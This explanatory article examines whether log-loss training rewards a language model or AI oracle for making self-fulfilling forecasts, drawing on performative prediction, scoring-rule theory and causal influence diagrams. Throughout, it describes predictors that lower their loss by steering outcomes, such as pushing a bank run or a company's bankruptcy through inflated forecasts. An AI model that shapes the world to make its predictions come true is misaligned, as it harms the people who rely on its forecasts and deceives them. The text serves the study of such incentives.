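# Whether log-loss rewards self-fulfilling outputs when a language model's predictions affect the world

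## What is log-loss, and how can a prediction change its own outcome?

A language model is a program that takes the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on a large body of existing writing by adjusting its parameters to give more probability to the tokens that actually came next. The usual measure of performance in this training is log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. The log score, long used to grade forecasters, is the same quantity with its sign reversed.

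A forecaster minimizes its expected log-loss by reporting the probability it believes. The proof assumes that the report doesn't affect the outcome. This is true of a forecast of tomorrow's tides, but a forecast that a named bank will fail may lead depositors to withdraw their money, which makes failure more likely. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what happens when a forecast can affect its outcome. They did so partly because of a proposal in AI safety to build oracles, AI systems that make forecasts or answer questions but do not autonomously pursue goals. Such a system could still move stock prices by forecasting them.

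### Why log-loss rewards honesty when the truth is fixed

If a forecaster gives probability pᵢ to outcome i of an event, and outcome i occurs, the log-loss is −log pᵢ. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 70% has a loss of 0.357 if the event happens and 1.204 if it does not. For a forecast of 100%, the loss is zero if the event happens and infinite if it does not.

For a text, the loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token, given all the tokens before it. The loss on the whole text is the sum of these losses. This sum is also minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the whole text, because the token probabilities multiply to give that probability and logarithms turn products into sums. Next-token prediction is therefore a series of forecasts, each scored by the same rule as the 70% forecast above.

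Now let qᵢ be the true probability of outcome i. The expected log-loss is

L(p, q) = −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ.

Adding and subtracting Σ qᵢ log qᵢ splits this into two parts:

L(p, q) = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ + Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) = H(q) + D(q‖p).

H(q) is the entropy of the true distribution, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. It is zero when the outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. D(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from the difference between the forecast p and the true distribution q. It is never negative, because log x ≤ x − 1 implies that −D(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≤ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) = 0, with equality only when p = q. When the forecaster cannot affect q, the entropy is constant, so the forecaster minimizes the expected loss by making the divergence zero, which requires reporting q.

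A scoring rule is strictly proper if, for every possible belief, reporting that belief honestly is the only way to get the best expected score. The log score is one such rule, and Oesterheld and colleagues give the quadratic score as another. They also use a theorem by Gneiting and Raftery that every strictly proper rule has a corresponding strictly convex function G, where G(q) is the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes q. For the log score, G is minus the entropy. A convex function over a range of probabilities is highest at an extreme, so under any strictly proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is highest when they are certain of some outcome. This is harmless as long as the forecast can't affect the outcome.

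A small case shows where it stops being harmless. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7.

| Announced probability | True probability | Entropy | Divergence | Expected log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.082 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.154 | 0.765 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 (moved by the announcement) | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |

In the first three rows, the entropy is constant and the honest forecast has the lowest expected loss. The last row supposes that announcing 0.9 raises the event's true probability to 0.9. The forecast is then perfectly accurate, and its expected loss is little more than half the lowest in the earlier rows, although nobody has learned anything new about the world. The entropy was constant before only because the forecast couldn't affect the outcome. Once q depends on p, both terms depend on p, and a forecaster can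 lower its loss either by predicting the outcome more accurately or by making the outcome easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call these two routes learning and steering. They calculate a new model's loss by taking its loss on the data the current model produces and adding the change caused by the new model's own effect on the data. In the table, moving the announcement from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the loss by 0.15 at the old odds, and the shift in the odds then lowers it by 0.44.

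### The response function

The response function f(p) is the probability of the event after someone announces the prediction p. The influence slope is how much f(p) changes per unit change in p. If the announcement makes no difference, f is constant and the slope is zero. If f(p) = p, the prediction is accurate once announced, and p is called a fixed point.

The example that Oesterheld and colleagues use is a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers consult the figure when they decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

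f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the newspaper prints 30%, the true probability of a run is about 25%. If it prints 70%, the true probability is about 72%. If it prints 100%, the bank still has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of surviving. The printed figure is exactly right at the fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because readers can rely on them, whereas readers learn little from a printed probability p that is far from the true probability f(p). But a run is nine times as likely at the highest fixed point as at the lowest, and honesty alone does not determine which one the newspaper should print.

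The slope in that example is positive over almost the whole range. It can also be positive in medicine. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead clinicians to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. The paper also describes models that hospitals use to predict readmission, where a high-risk prediction can trigger follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital. Here the slope is negative and the prediction is self-defeating. The same thing happens when a navigation service reports a clear road and drivers crowd onto it.

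A self-defeating prediction isn't necessarily harmful. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) discusses American school districts that predict each student's chance of graduating and give extra help to those with low scores. A low score may turn out wrong because the student got that help and graduated. Log-loss, applied to the score and the eventual outcome, would still penalize the prediction.

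### Why "the sun will rise" is not a self-fulfilling prediction

Oesterheld and colleagues use "fixed point" and "self-fulfilling" interchangeably, but it is useful to distinguish them. "The sun will rise tomorrow, with probability practically 1" is a fixed point because it is still accurate after it is announced. It is not self-fulfilling, because f is flat. Announcing a 5% chance of sunrise would be a very bad forecast, because it would not make sunrise any less likely.

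The sociologist Robert Merton drew this contrast when he introduced the term. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, tells a parable of a solvent bank that collapses because its depositors come to believe a rumour of insolvency, and he sets it against Halley's comet, whose orbit is indifferent to astronomers. His definition requires the original belief to be false, a "false definition of the situation" that provokes the behaviour which makes it true. (The opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", he leaves to a footnote.)

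Requiring the initial belief to be false causes trouble, because it is often hard to say what was true before anyone formed a belief about it. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, replaces this requirement with a counterfactual test of whether a different belief would have changed the outcome. Suppose a teacher believes a pupil is gifted and teaches her with more care, and the pupil does well. The belief fulfilled itself if she would have done poorly under a teacher who thought her mediocre, but it was simply correct if she would have done well regardless. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake one case for the other. That condition matters to a sociologist explaining why false beliefs persist, but log-loss is the same whether or not anyone misunderstands the cause.

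A self-fulfilling forecast is a fixed point whose outcome is likely partly because it was predicted. The influence slope at the fixed point is a useful clue, but it can be zero even when the forecast is self-fulfilling. Suppose depositors withdraw their money whenever the published probability of a bank's failure exceeds 0.5 and otherwise leave it there, so that f is 0.9 above the threshold and 0.1 below it. At 0.9 the slope is zero, because a small change in the forecast doesn't change what depositors do. The forecast is still self-fulfilling, because publishing 0.1 would have lowered the probability of failure to 0.1.

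A track record cannot show whether a predictor foresaw the outcomes or influenced them. Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a predictor can shape outcomes so that they look exactly like draws from its own forecasts. An observer who sees only those forecasts and outcomes may conclude that the predictor is very good and has no influence. The data show f only at the announced forecasts, but measuring influence also requires knowing f at other values. To learn that, the forecasts have to vary, ideally at random.

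### From economic forecasting to performative prediction

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise his argument, any forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome it predicted. Correcting for this reaction seemed only to lead to endless further corrections. *Reflexive Prediction*, a later reply by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani to the philosopher Roger Buck, describes how the forecaster adjusts for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the adjusted forecast, and so on.

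Suppose the probability of a traffic jam is f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, where p is the announced probability. Announcing 0.8 lowers the probability to 0.32. Announcing 0.32 raises it to about 0.61, and announcing that figure gives about 0.44. But announcing 0.5 produces exactly 0.5, so that forecast matches the probability it causes.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in the same year, showed that under broad conditions some forecast p satisfies f(p) = p. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, while Simon studied election forecasts that produce bandwagon or underdog effects. Both results require only that f be continuous. For a single probability, the proof is short. Since f(p) is itself a probability, it cannot be below p when p = 0 or above p when p = 1. A continuous curve that starts on or above the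 diagonal and ends on or below it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and any meeting point is a fixed point. With more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists. If f also changes by less than some constant fraction, below one, of any change in p, there is exactly one fixed point.

Without continuity, there may be no accurate prediction. Suppose drivers abandon a road whenever an app puts the chance of a jam at 0.5 or more, so that the true chance is 0.2 when they do and 0.9 when they don't. No single announcement is then accurate. Perdomo shows that predictors which randomise can get round this, and that a learner can find them efficiently from data without assuming smoothness. An app that announced 0.499 on three days out of seven and 0.501 on the other four would be right on average, since 3/7 × 0.9 + 4/7 × 0.2 = 0.5. The guarantee holds only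 for a chosen collection of statistical tests, and a test that separated the 0.499 days from the 0.501 days would show that this app's forecasts are inaccurate.

An accurate public forecast can still be a poor one. Perdomo constructs predictors that pass every test of accuracy but explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, suppose an event is certain to happen if the forecast is above 0.5, certain not to happen if it is below 0.5, and a coin toss if it is exactly 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 is accurate, because the event's probability is then 0.5, but it has a higher expected log-loss than a forecast of 0.51. The 1954 proofs established that public forecasts can come true, but not which ones a forecaster would choose under a given loss.

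Philosophers had mostly dropped the subject by the end of the 1970s, believing its problems were minor or easy to avoid. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* calls that consensus premature. Machine learning took up the subject much later. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues published the paper that named performative prediction, after the philosophers' term "performative utterance", a sentence such as "I apologize" that does something by being spoken. Their central idea is a map from each model to the data that appear once someone deploys it. The field uses this map to define two targets. The first is the model with the lowest loss on the data it brings about (a score-maximising prediction, when the model is a single forecast). The second is the model that is best on the data it has already brought about, with those data held fixed (a stable prediction).

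The field covers more than ordinary forecasts. In a 2026 survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues include loan applicants who alter their finances to get a better result from a credit model, and they argue that adversarial attacks on classifiers fit the same framework. The response function f describes a narrower case called outcome performativity, in which a prediction about a case can change what happens in that case but not the information that went into the prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records how outcomes shift across many different deployed models. Collecting one would be expensive and perhaps unethical, and it would cover only the models that someone had tried. Most experiments therefore use responses that the researchers specified themselves.

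### The loss on a text and the score of a stated probability

With language models, the same sentence can give rise to two different losses, which are easily confused. Suppose a weather column in the training data reads "The chance of rain tomorrow is 72%", and the model gave probability 0.2 to the token "72". Its loss on that token is −log 0.2, or 1.61, whether or not it rained. Now suppose a user asks the finished model about tomorrow, the model writes "72%", and someone checks the weather the next day. The log-loss of the stated forecast is 0.33 if it rained and 1.27 if it stayed dry. The first loss is calculated from the model's probability for a piece of text, and the second from the probability stated in the text.

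Predicting text well and forecasting events well can require different outputs. If columnists habitually write "90%" on days when rain falls 70% of the time, the model with the lowest loss on their columns will predict "90%". As a forecast of rain on those days, 90% has an expected log-loss of 0.765, compared with 0.611 for 70%. Low loss on text about the future is evidence that a model imitates the writers of such text well, including their errors.

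In an intermediate case, a model that has seen nothing later than Monday predicts the text of a Wednesday report on whether it rained on Tuesday. The model must divide its probability between "rained" and "stayed dry", so its token probabilities act as a forecast, and the token loss is close to the negative of the event's log score. The match is imperfect because reporters can word the news in many ways and newspapers don't report a representative sample of events.

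A claim that a model "minimises log-loss" is incomplete unless it specifies whether the loss is on tokens or on stated forecasts. Ordinary training on text computes the token loss automatically at every position. Someone has to compute a stated forecast's log score once the outcome is known, and that score affects the model only if developers use it in later training or to decide which model to keep.

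## Can a model trained on a fixed corpus lower its loss by influencing the world?

In pre-training, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, developers compute the token loss on a corpus, a body of text they collected beforehand. The text stays the same whatever the model predicts. Suppose 100 weather reports in the corpus share an opening, and 70 of them continue with "rained" and 30 with "stayed". The average loss at that point is lowest when the model gives "rained" a probability of 0.7. The forecaster in the earlier table could do better by announcing 0.9 because the announcement raised the true probability to 0.9. Here, predicting 0.9 would increase the loss, because only 70 of the 100 reports would still continue with "rained".

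### The diagram of corpus training

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects. It has nodes for the decision, the utility (the quantity to maximize) and other relevant variables. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams to work out which variables a system trained on a given objective could benefit from influencing.

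In pre-training, the decision is the choice of parameters, and the utility is minus the log-loss. The arrows are:

- corpus → context (the tokens so far)
- corpus → target (the token that actually came next)
- context → prediction
- parameters → prediction
- prediction → loss
- target → loss

The diagram has no arrow out of the loss and none from the prediction to the target. It needs only one decision node, the parameters, because training picks one set to use at every position in every text. Calling the parameters a decision doesn't imply that the network decides anything.

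### The test for a control incentive

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive on a variable X. Roughly, it exists if the decision's effect on X, separated from everything else the decision does, would make a difference to expected utility. Let U be the utility and X_d the value X would take under decision d. The incentive exists if, for every optimal way of making the decision, some d gives

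E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U],

where only X changes and the decision's other effects stay as they were.

They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path (a route that follows the arrows) runs from the decision through X to the utility. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value under every decision. If no path leads from X to the utility, changing X does not affect the utility. In either case, the two expectations are equal, so there is no incentive. They also show that whenever the path exists, some choice of probabilities and utilities creates the incentive, though others may not.

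Their example is a system that recommends posts and gets utility from clicks. The posts change the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system can have an incentive to shift those opinions, perhaps towards ones that make clicks more predictable. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, but the posts come too late to change them, so the system has no incentive to control them.

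To apply the test to pre-training, we take the target as X. The target has an arrow to the loss, but no path runs from the parameters to the target. The only arrow out of the parameters goes to the prediction, and the only arrow out of the prediction goes to the loss, where the path ends. The parameters therefore have no path to the context or the corpus either. The prediction does lie on a path from the parameters to the loss, as expected, because the purpose of training is to change predictions.

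The target does have what Everitt and colleagues call value of control, meaning that the loss would be lower if someone could set the target at will. A corpus of one word repeated a million times would give a loss close to zero. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, an earlier paper from 2019, used this broader idea as its main test. The paper compares a variable that is useful to control but out of reach to the strength of gravity, which people might like to reduce but can't. The low loss on easy text is therefore no evidence that pre-training rewards making text easier.

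### Why the context comes from the corpus

In pre-training, a model's early predictions in a text can't affect its later ones, because the context always consists of the corpus's own tokens. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, write the token loss at position i as ℓᵢ = −log p(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁, …, xᵢ), where every x is a token from the corpus. Suppose the corpus contains "The bank reopened on Monday", and after "The bank" the model gives a probability of 0.8 to "failed". The training program computes the loss on "reopened" and then supplies "The bank reopened" as the next context, so "failed" never appears in it. Researchers call this procedure teacher forcing.

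When someone uses the finished model to write, however, the program draws each token from the model's prediction and adds it to the context, so early outputs change later contexts. If training scored the model on text produced this way, the parameters could also affect later losses through these early outputs. The model could then lower its later losses by starting a repetitive list.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, call a predictor myopic if it makes each output the best prediction possible, instead of choosing early outputs to make later predictions easier. Under teacher forcing, choosing early outputs this way doesn't lower the loss. For example, distorting the prediction of the fifth token raises the loss there and doesn't change the sixth token. Monea and colleagues trained four versions of the same network, whose final losses at the largest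 size ranged from 2.39 to 2.46. The versions predicted differently but received the same text in the same order.

### Computation that serves later tokens

Computation at one token can still affect the loss at later tokens inside the network. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, the network computes a list of numbers at each token, called a hidden state. It uses this state to predict the next token, and the computations at later tokens can also use it. Training therefore adjusts the computation at one token partly to reduce the loss at later ones.

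Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make this explicit. Let θᵢ be the parameters as the network uses them at position i, although in practice they are the same everywhere. The gradient, which gives the direction in which training changes the parameters, is then

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇_θᵢ ℓⱼ.

The terms with j = i improve the current prediction, while those with j > i reward computation at position i that lowers a later loss, possibly making the current prediction worse. This looks like an exception to the claim that early predictions cannot lower later losses.

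Wu and colleagues consider two explanations for why hidden states contain information about later tokens. Under "pre-caching", the network computes something useless for the current prediction because it will help later. Under "breadcrumbs", whatever helps the current prediction happens to help later ones too. To measure pre-caching, they trained models with a stop-gradient, which treats earlier hidden states as constants when computing the gradient. This removes the terms with j > i. Later positions can still read the earlier states, but training no longer shapes those states for later use. They also call these models myopic, but here the word refers to hidden states, not outputs.

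They first built a numerical task that is hard without pre-caching. At each step the network usually just repeats the current number, but with probability p it must output a sum of sines computed from the ten previous numbers. A small network does much better if it computes each number's sine when the number arrives and stores it. Networks with ordinary training did this even at p = 0.01, where about 90% of the stored values are never needed. Their error, which is scaled by p and is not a log-loss in this task, was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic networks and 1.26 for always answering zero.

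On ordinary text the effect was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained several versions of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, with these results:

| Version | Hidden states available from earlier tokens | Log-loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Shaped for current and later predictions | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Shaped only for their own next token | 3.40 |
| Local myopic | Borrowed from the finished ordinary model | 3.26 |
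| Bigram | None | 5.33 |

Without training for later use, the loss rises by 0.12. Removing access to earlier states raises it by 2.05, so most of the benefit of context comes from breadcrumbs, information computed for the current token that also helps predict later ones. The local myopic model has the ordinary model's stored information but can devote all its own computation to the next token. Its loss is only 0.02 lower, so ordinary GPT-2 gives up very little current accuracy to prepare for later tokens.

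The texts were only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for preparation to help. Wu and colleagues also found that the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size in the Pythia family, which they tested up to 2.8 billion parameters. They started those runs from models that had already been trained the ordinary way, so part of the larger gap may exist because the models hadn't fully adjusted to myopic training.

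Later work found a larger role for stored computation in some settings. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained very small models on simple children's stories and got a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. Yet information about grammar was about equally easy to recover from both kinds of model, so the missing preparation must have mattered for something else. They also removed individual features from the hidden states of Google's language model Gemma 2 and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. The features that mattered most for later predictions were less useful than others for reading off upcoming tokens. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. A hidden state may reveal a coming word only because the same information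 helps with the current word.

Monea and colleagues tested whether the two uses of a hidden state compete. They inserted an extra token after each real one and had the network make its prediction there. Later positions could read the hidden states at the real tokens, but could read those at the extra tokens only for a short time. This lowered the loss by 0.042 in a network of 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one of 1.68 billion. Some of the gain came from the additional computation. A control with the same extra step but no separation of the two uses achieved about half of the gain in the smallest network and a larger share in the largest, leaving a difference of about 0.02 at every size. This difference resembles the sacrifice Wu and colleagues measured, although the two experiments define it differently.

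Rhyming verse gives striking examples of models preparing for later words. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes work by Lindsey and colleagues in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a first line ending in "grab it", planned ahead for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of such planning in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) cautions that researchers may be able to read the coming rhyme from a hidden state that the model does not use to produce it. A stricter test is to swap in the hidden state from a run with a different rhyme and see whether the ending changes.

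When these models wrote their own lines, their early words could help them reach the rhyme. Poets had already written the couplets in the pre-training data, and probably chose the middle of each line with the rhyme in mind. A network that guesses the rhyme early can therefore predict the middle better. Training on finished verse can thus produce planning without rewarding the network for changing the verse.

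The graphical test gives the same result for all these experiments. Adding the hidden states to the diagram creates a path from the parameters through an early hidden state to a later prediction and its loss. So there can be a control incentive on the hidden states, and the numerical task shows a strong one. But no arrow runs from a hidden state to a target. A network that gives up some accuracy at one token to store information for another does not change the text at either.

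### What the diagram leaves open

The corpus loss gives no reward for influencing the world, but this doesn't determine how the trained network behaves where influence is possible. Hubinger and colleagues list many things a language model might turn out to be, including a loose collection of heuristics, a predictive model of the world and an agent that maximizes long-run predictive accuracy. If two of these gave the same probabilities throughout the corpus, they would have the same loss, so the loss would not favor either. They could still act differently once their outputs had consequences. Hubinger and colleagues therefore warn that a model known only to have been trained on prediction "could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution", meaning on inputs unlike its training data.

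Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) make a more definite claim in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*. They write that a system trained on independently produced labels keeps acting, once deployed, as if its answers had no effect on the outcome. They conclude this by treating a trained system as an agent that still optimizes its training reward. That assumption may predict behaviour well, but the lack of an arrow from answers to labels in the training diagram does not show that it is true.

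This conclusion also depends on the diagram being correct. If developers removed passages that the current model predicted badly and continued training on the rest, the model's predictions would affect its later targets. Web text collected after the release of earlier models can contain their outputs, which adds an arrow from those models to the new corpus. But in a single run on a finished corpus, the new model's predictions still cannot affect their targets.

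### The diagram for live forecasting

Now suppose that developers publish a model's forecasts, wait for the outcomes and train the model on the resulting log-loss. The outcome takes the place of the target. The parameters and the question determine the forecast, and the forecast and the outcome determine the loss, as before. But people read the forecast and act on it, so there is a new arrow from forecast to outcome. The diagram now contains the path

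parameters → forecast → outcome → loss.

The decision can affect the outcome, which in turn affects the loss, so the test allows a control incentive on the outcome. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that forecasts a company's share price. Because people trust the forecast, it bankrupts the company, and the system receives full reward for accuracy.

A model has an incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts only if its forecasts affect outcomes and those outcomes affect its loss. If people consult a model but nobody scores its forecasts, only the first condition holds.

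| Setting | Can the prediction affect the outcome or target? | Does the outcome or target affect the training loss? | Can there be a control incentive on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a fixed corpus | No | Yes | No |
| Use after training, with no scoring | Yes | No | No |
| Live forecasting, with training on the scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The middle row describes what the training loss rewards, and a model in that position can still influence people.

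The diagram doesn't show the strength or direction of the incentive in live forecasting. It would have the same arrow if the forecast were self-defeating, or if people hardly reacted to it. The response function f describes these differences, and the expected loss of each forecast depends on them.

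## If a prediction moves the outcome, which prediction has the lowest expected log-loss?

When announcing p gives an event the probability f(p), the expected log-loss of the announcement is

L(p) = −f(p) log p − (1 − f(p)) log(1 − p).

As before, the expected log-loss equals the entropy of the outcome plus the divergence between the outcome's distribution and the forecast. The score-maximising prediction is the p that minimises this sum. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would minimise the divergence alone, and would accept any fixed point because the divergence there is zero.

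### Log-loss ranks accurate forecasts by predictability

At a fixed point the divergence is zero, so the expected log-loss is the entropy of the outcome. The newspaper's forecast of a bank run had fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, with expected losses of 0.325, 0.673 and 0.325. The 60% forecast has about twice the loss of the others, although it is just as accurate.

Self-fulfilling predictions of a 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run have the same expected log-loss. Depositors would much prefer the 10% chance, but the expected loss depends only on how predictable the outcome is, and that is the same whether the 90% probability falls on a run or on no run. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) makes the general point that a scored predictor can choose whichever self-fulfilling answer gives it the lowest loss.

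Log-loss isn't the only scoring rule that ranks the middle forecast low. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, a fixed point that is a weighted average of other fixed points never has the best expected score. This is because G, the function from the first section that gives the expected score of an honest forecast, is strictly convex. Its value at a weighted average of several points is lower than the weighted average of its values at those points, so at least one of them has a higher expected score.

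With more than two outcomes, the fixed point with the lowest expected log-loss is not always the one whose top outcome is most probable. Suppose one fixed point gives three outcomes probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, and another gives them 70%, 15% and 15%. Expected log-loss at a fixed point equals the entropy, which is 0.693 for the first and 0.819 for the second, so the first has the lower expected log-loss.

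### Why the best forecast is usually inaccurate

The forecaster doesn't have to choose a fixed point. To find the best forecast overall, differentiate the expected loss:

L′(p) = (p − f(p)) / (p(1 − p)) − f′(p) log(p/(1 − p)).

Here f′(p) is the influence slope. The first term comes from the forecast's inaccuracy and vanishes at a fixed point. The second comes from the forecast's influence on the outcome. At the best forecast strictly between 0 and 1, if f is smooth there, the two terms cancel:

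p − f(p) = f′(p) · p(1 − p) · log(p/(1 − p)).

The left side is the forecast's error. At a fixed point it is zero, but the right side is zero only if the influence slope is zero or p is 0.5. At any other fixed point, the forecaster can lower its loss by moving the forecast slightly in one direction. The divergence is at its minimum there, so a small move of size d increases it by an amount proportional to d². The same move changes the entropy by an amount proportional to d, which is the larger change when d is small enough.

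The simplest case is a linear response with fixed point p* and slope s:

f(p) = p* + s(p − p*).

The condition becomes

(1 − s)(p − p*) = s · p(1 − p) · log(p/(1 − p)),

which has to be solved numerically. For a fixed point of 0.7 and slopes of 0.25 and −0.25, the results are:

| Slope | Forecast | Announced probability | True probability | Entropy | Divergence | Expected log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
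| Either | Honest | 0.7000 | 0.7000 | 0.6109 | 0 | 0.6109 |
| 0.25 | Best | 0.7715 | 0.7179 | 0.5949 | 0.0078 | 0.6027 |
| −0.25 | Best | 0.6689 | 0.7078 | 0.6041 | 0.0035 | 0.6076 |

With the positive slope, the forecaster announces about 77% for an event that then has a 72% chance. The exaggeration makes the event slightly more likely and therefore slightly easier to predict. This lowers the entropy by 0.016, while the inaccuracy of the forecast adds 0.008 to the expected log-loss.

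With the negative slope, the forecaster understates the probability. Announcing 67% raises the true probability to about 71%, for example because people who would have prevented the event relax when they see the lower figure. This forecast has a lower expected loss than the honest 70%, even though it moves the true probability away from the announced figure.

Elections may have a negative slope of this kind, because supporters of a candidate who looks certain to win may stay at home. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models this with a response that pulls the true probability towards 50% as the forecast becomes more extreme. For a candidate who would otherwise have an 80% chance, Chan's formula gives

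f(p) = 0.8 − 1.2(p − 0.5)².

The accurate forecast is about 73%. The forecast with the lowest expected log-loss is about 68%, which gives the candidate a 76% chance of winning. A pollster trying to minimize log-loss would therefore make the race look closer than it is, to make the result more certain.

The same calculation breaks the tie in the bank example. If the newspaper's AI can print any figure, the best low forecast is about 5.5%, which gives a run a probability of 8.6% and has an expected loss of 0.301. The best high forecast is about 97.3%, which gives a run a probability of 93.7% and has an expected loss of 0.252. The high forecast has the lower loss because the influence slope is steeper around 90% than around 10% (0.64 against 0.40 at the fixed points), so exaggerating there increases the outcome's predictability more. Log-loss treats a run and a non-run symmetrically, but with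 this response function, the forecast with the lowest expected loss makes a run very likely.

### How often accurate forecasts fail to be optimal

Oesterheld and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point that gives every outcome some probability, there is a response function for which this is the only fixed point but some other forecast has a higher expected score. The function can be chosen so that its slope stays below 1, which means it dampens every change in the forecast.

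The proof starts from a world in which every forecast comes true, f(p) = p. Because the honest score is strictly convex, some forecast p′ in that world has a higher score than p*. Now pull the response slightly towards p*, by setting

f(p) = (1 − α)p + αp*

for a small positive α. The only fixed point left is p*. But the expected score of p′ changes continuously with α, so for small enough α it is still higher than the score of p*.

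This proposition shows only that such a response exists for each fixed point. If the response is linear, for example, an honest forecast of 50% has the lowest expected log-loss when the slope is between 0 and 0.5, but a higher loss than nearby forecasts when the slope is above 0.5. At a slope of 0.8, forecasting 50% has an expected loss of 0.693, while forecasting 96% gives the event an 87% chance and has an expected loss of 0.460.

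Theorem 2 of the same paper shows that if the response function is drawn at random, then with probability 1 no forecast that gives every outcome some probability is both accurate and score-maximising. The theorem assumes that the scoring rule is twice differentiable and that the response function is drawn from a distribution over functions with two continuous derivatives. It also assumes that the function's value and rate of change at each forecast have a bounded joint density, so no exact combination of the two has positive probability. With two outcomes and log-loss, the result follows from the condition above, because an accurate optimum would need a fixed point exactly at 0.5 or exactly where the slope is zero, and a random smooth function almost never has one.

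The "almost never" result depends on the theorem's assumptions. The density condition excludes the ordinary case in which nobody reacts to the forecast, because a constant response function has a slope of zero everywhere. The theorem therefore can't be used to estimate what share of real forecasts would be dishonest under log-loss. The theorem also excludes responses with jumps, which are plausible wherever people act at a cutoff. In the earlier example, where depositors withdraw their money when the published figure exceeds 50%, the forecasts with the lowest loss are 10% and 90%, and both are accurate.

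Cutoffs can also produce large errors. Suppose the chance of a run is 60%, but rises to 90% if the newspaper prints 95% or more. The only accurate forecast is 60%, which has an expected loss of 0.673, while printing 95% has an expected loss of 0.346.

For linear responses, Chan gets a stronger result than Proposition 1. Under any strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike, and with any positive slope, if the honest forecast is not 0%, 50% or 100%, some slightly different forecast has a better expected score. In simulations with the logarithmic, quadratic and spherical scores, experts did best by overstating probabilities above 50% and understating those below, even when Chan added an audit that fined them for misreporting. The expected fine grew with the square of the error, so it was negligible for a small enough lie. Larger fines brought the best forecast closer to the honest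 one but did not make them equal.

### How inaccurate the best forecast can be

The first-order condition also limits the error. For log-loss and two outcomes, p(1 − p) · |log(p/(1 − p))| is at most about 0.224, which it reaches near p = 18% and p = 82%. The best forecast therefore differs from the true probability by at most 0.224 times the largest absolute slope of f. (Oesterheld and colleagues give the constant as 0.316 because they measure Euclidean distance, which counts the error in both outcomes.) With a slope of 0.25, the limit is 5.6 percentage points, and the exaggerated forecast of 77% is off by 5.4.

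Under the quadratic score, the best forecast can differ from the true probability by at most half the slope, or 12.5 points for a slope of 0.25. In the example with a fixed point of 70%, the best quadratic forecast is 80%, which makes the true probability 72.5%. Log-loss penalizes overconfidence near 0% and 100% more heavily, which keeps its best forecasts closer to the true probability.

An error on a rare event can look trivial in percentage points. With a fixed point of 1% and a slope of 0.25, for example, the forecast with the lowest expected log-loss is about 0.35%, while the true probability is about 0.84%. The difference is only about half a percentage point, but anyone who relied on the forecast would underestimate the risk by a factor of 2.4. Oesterheld and colleagues also measured errors in log-odds, which compare probabilities by ratio, and found that under the log score the errors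 stayed large for fixed points near 0% and 100%.

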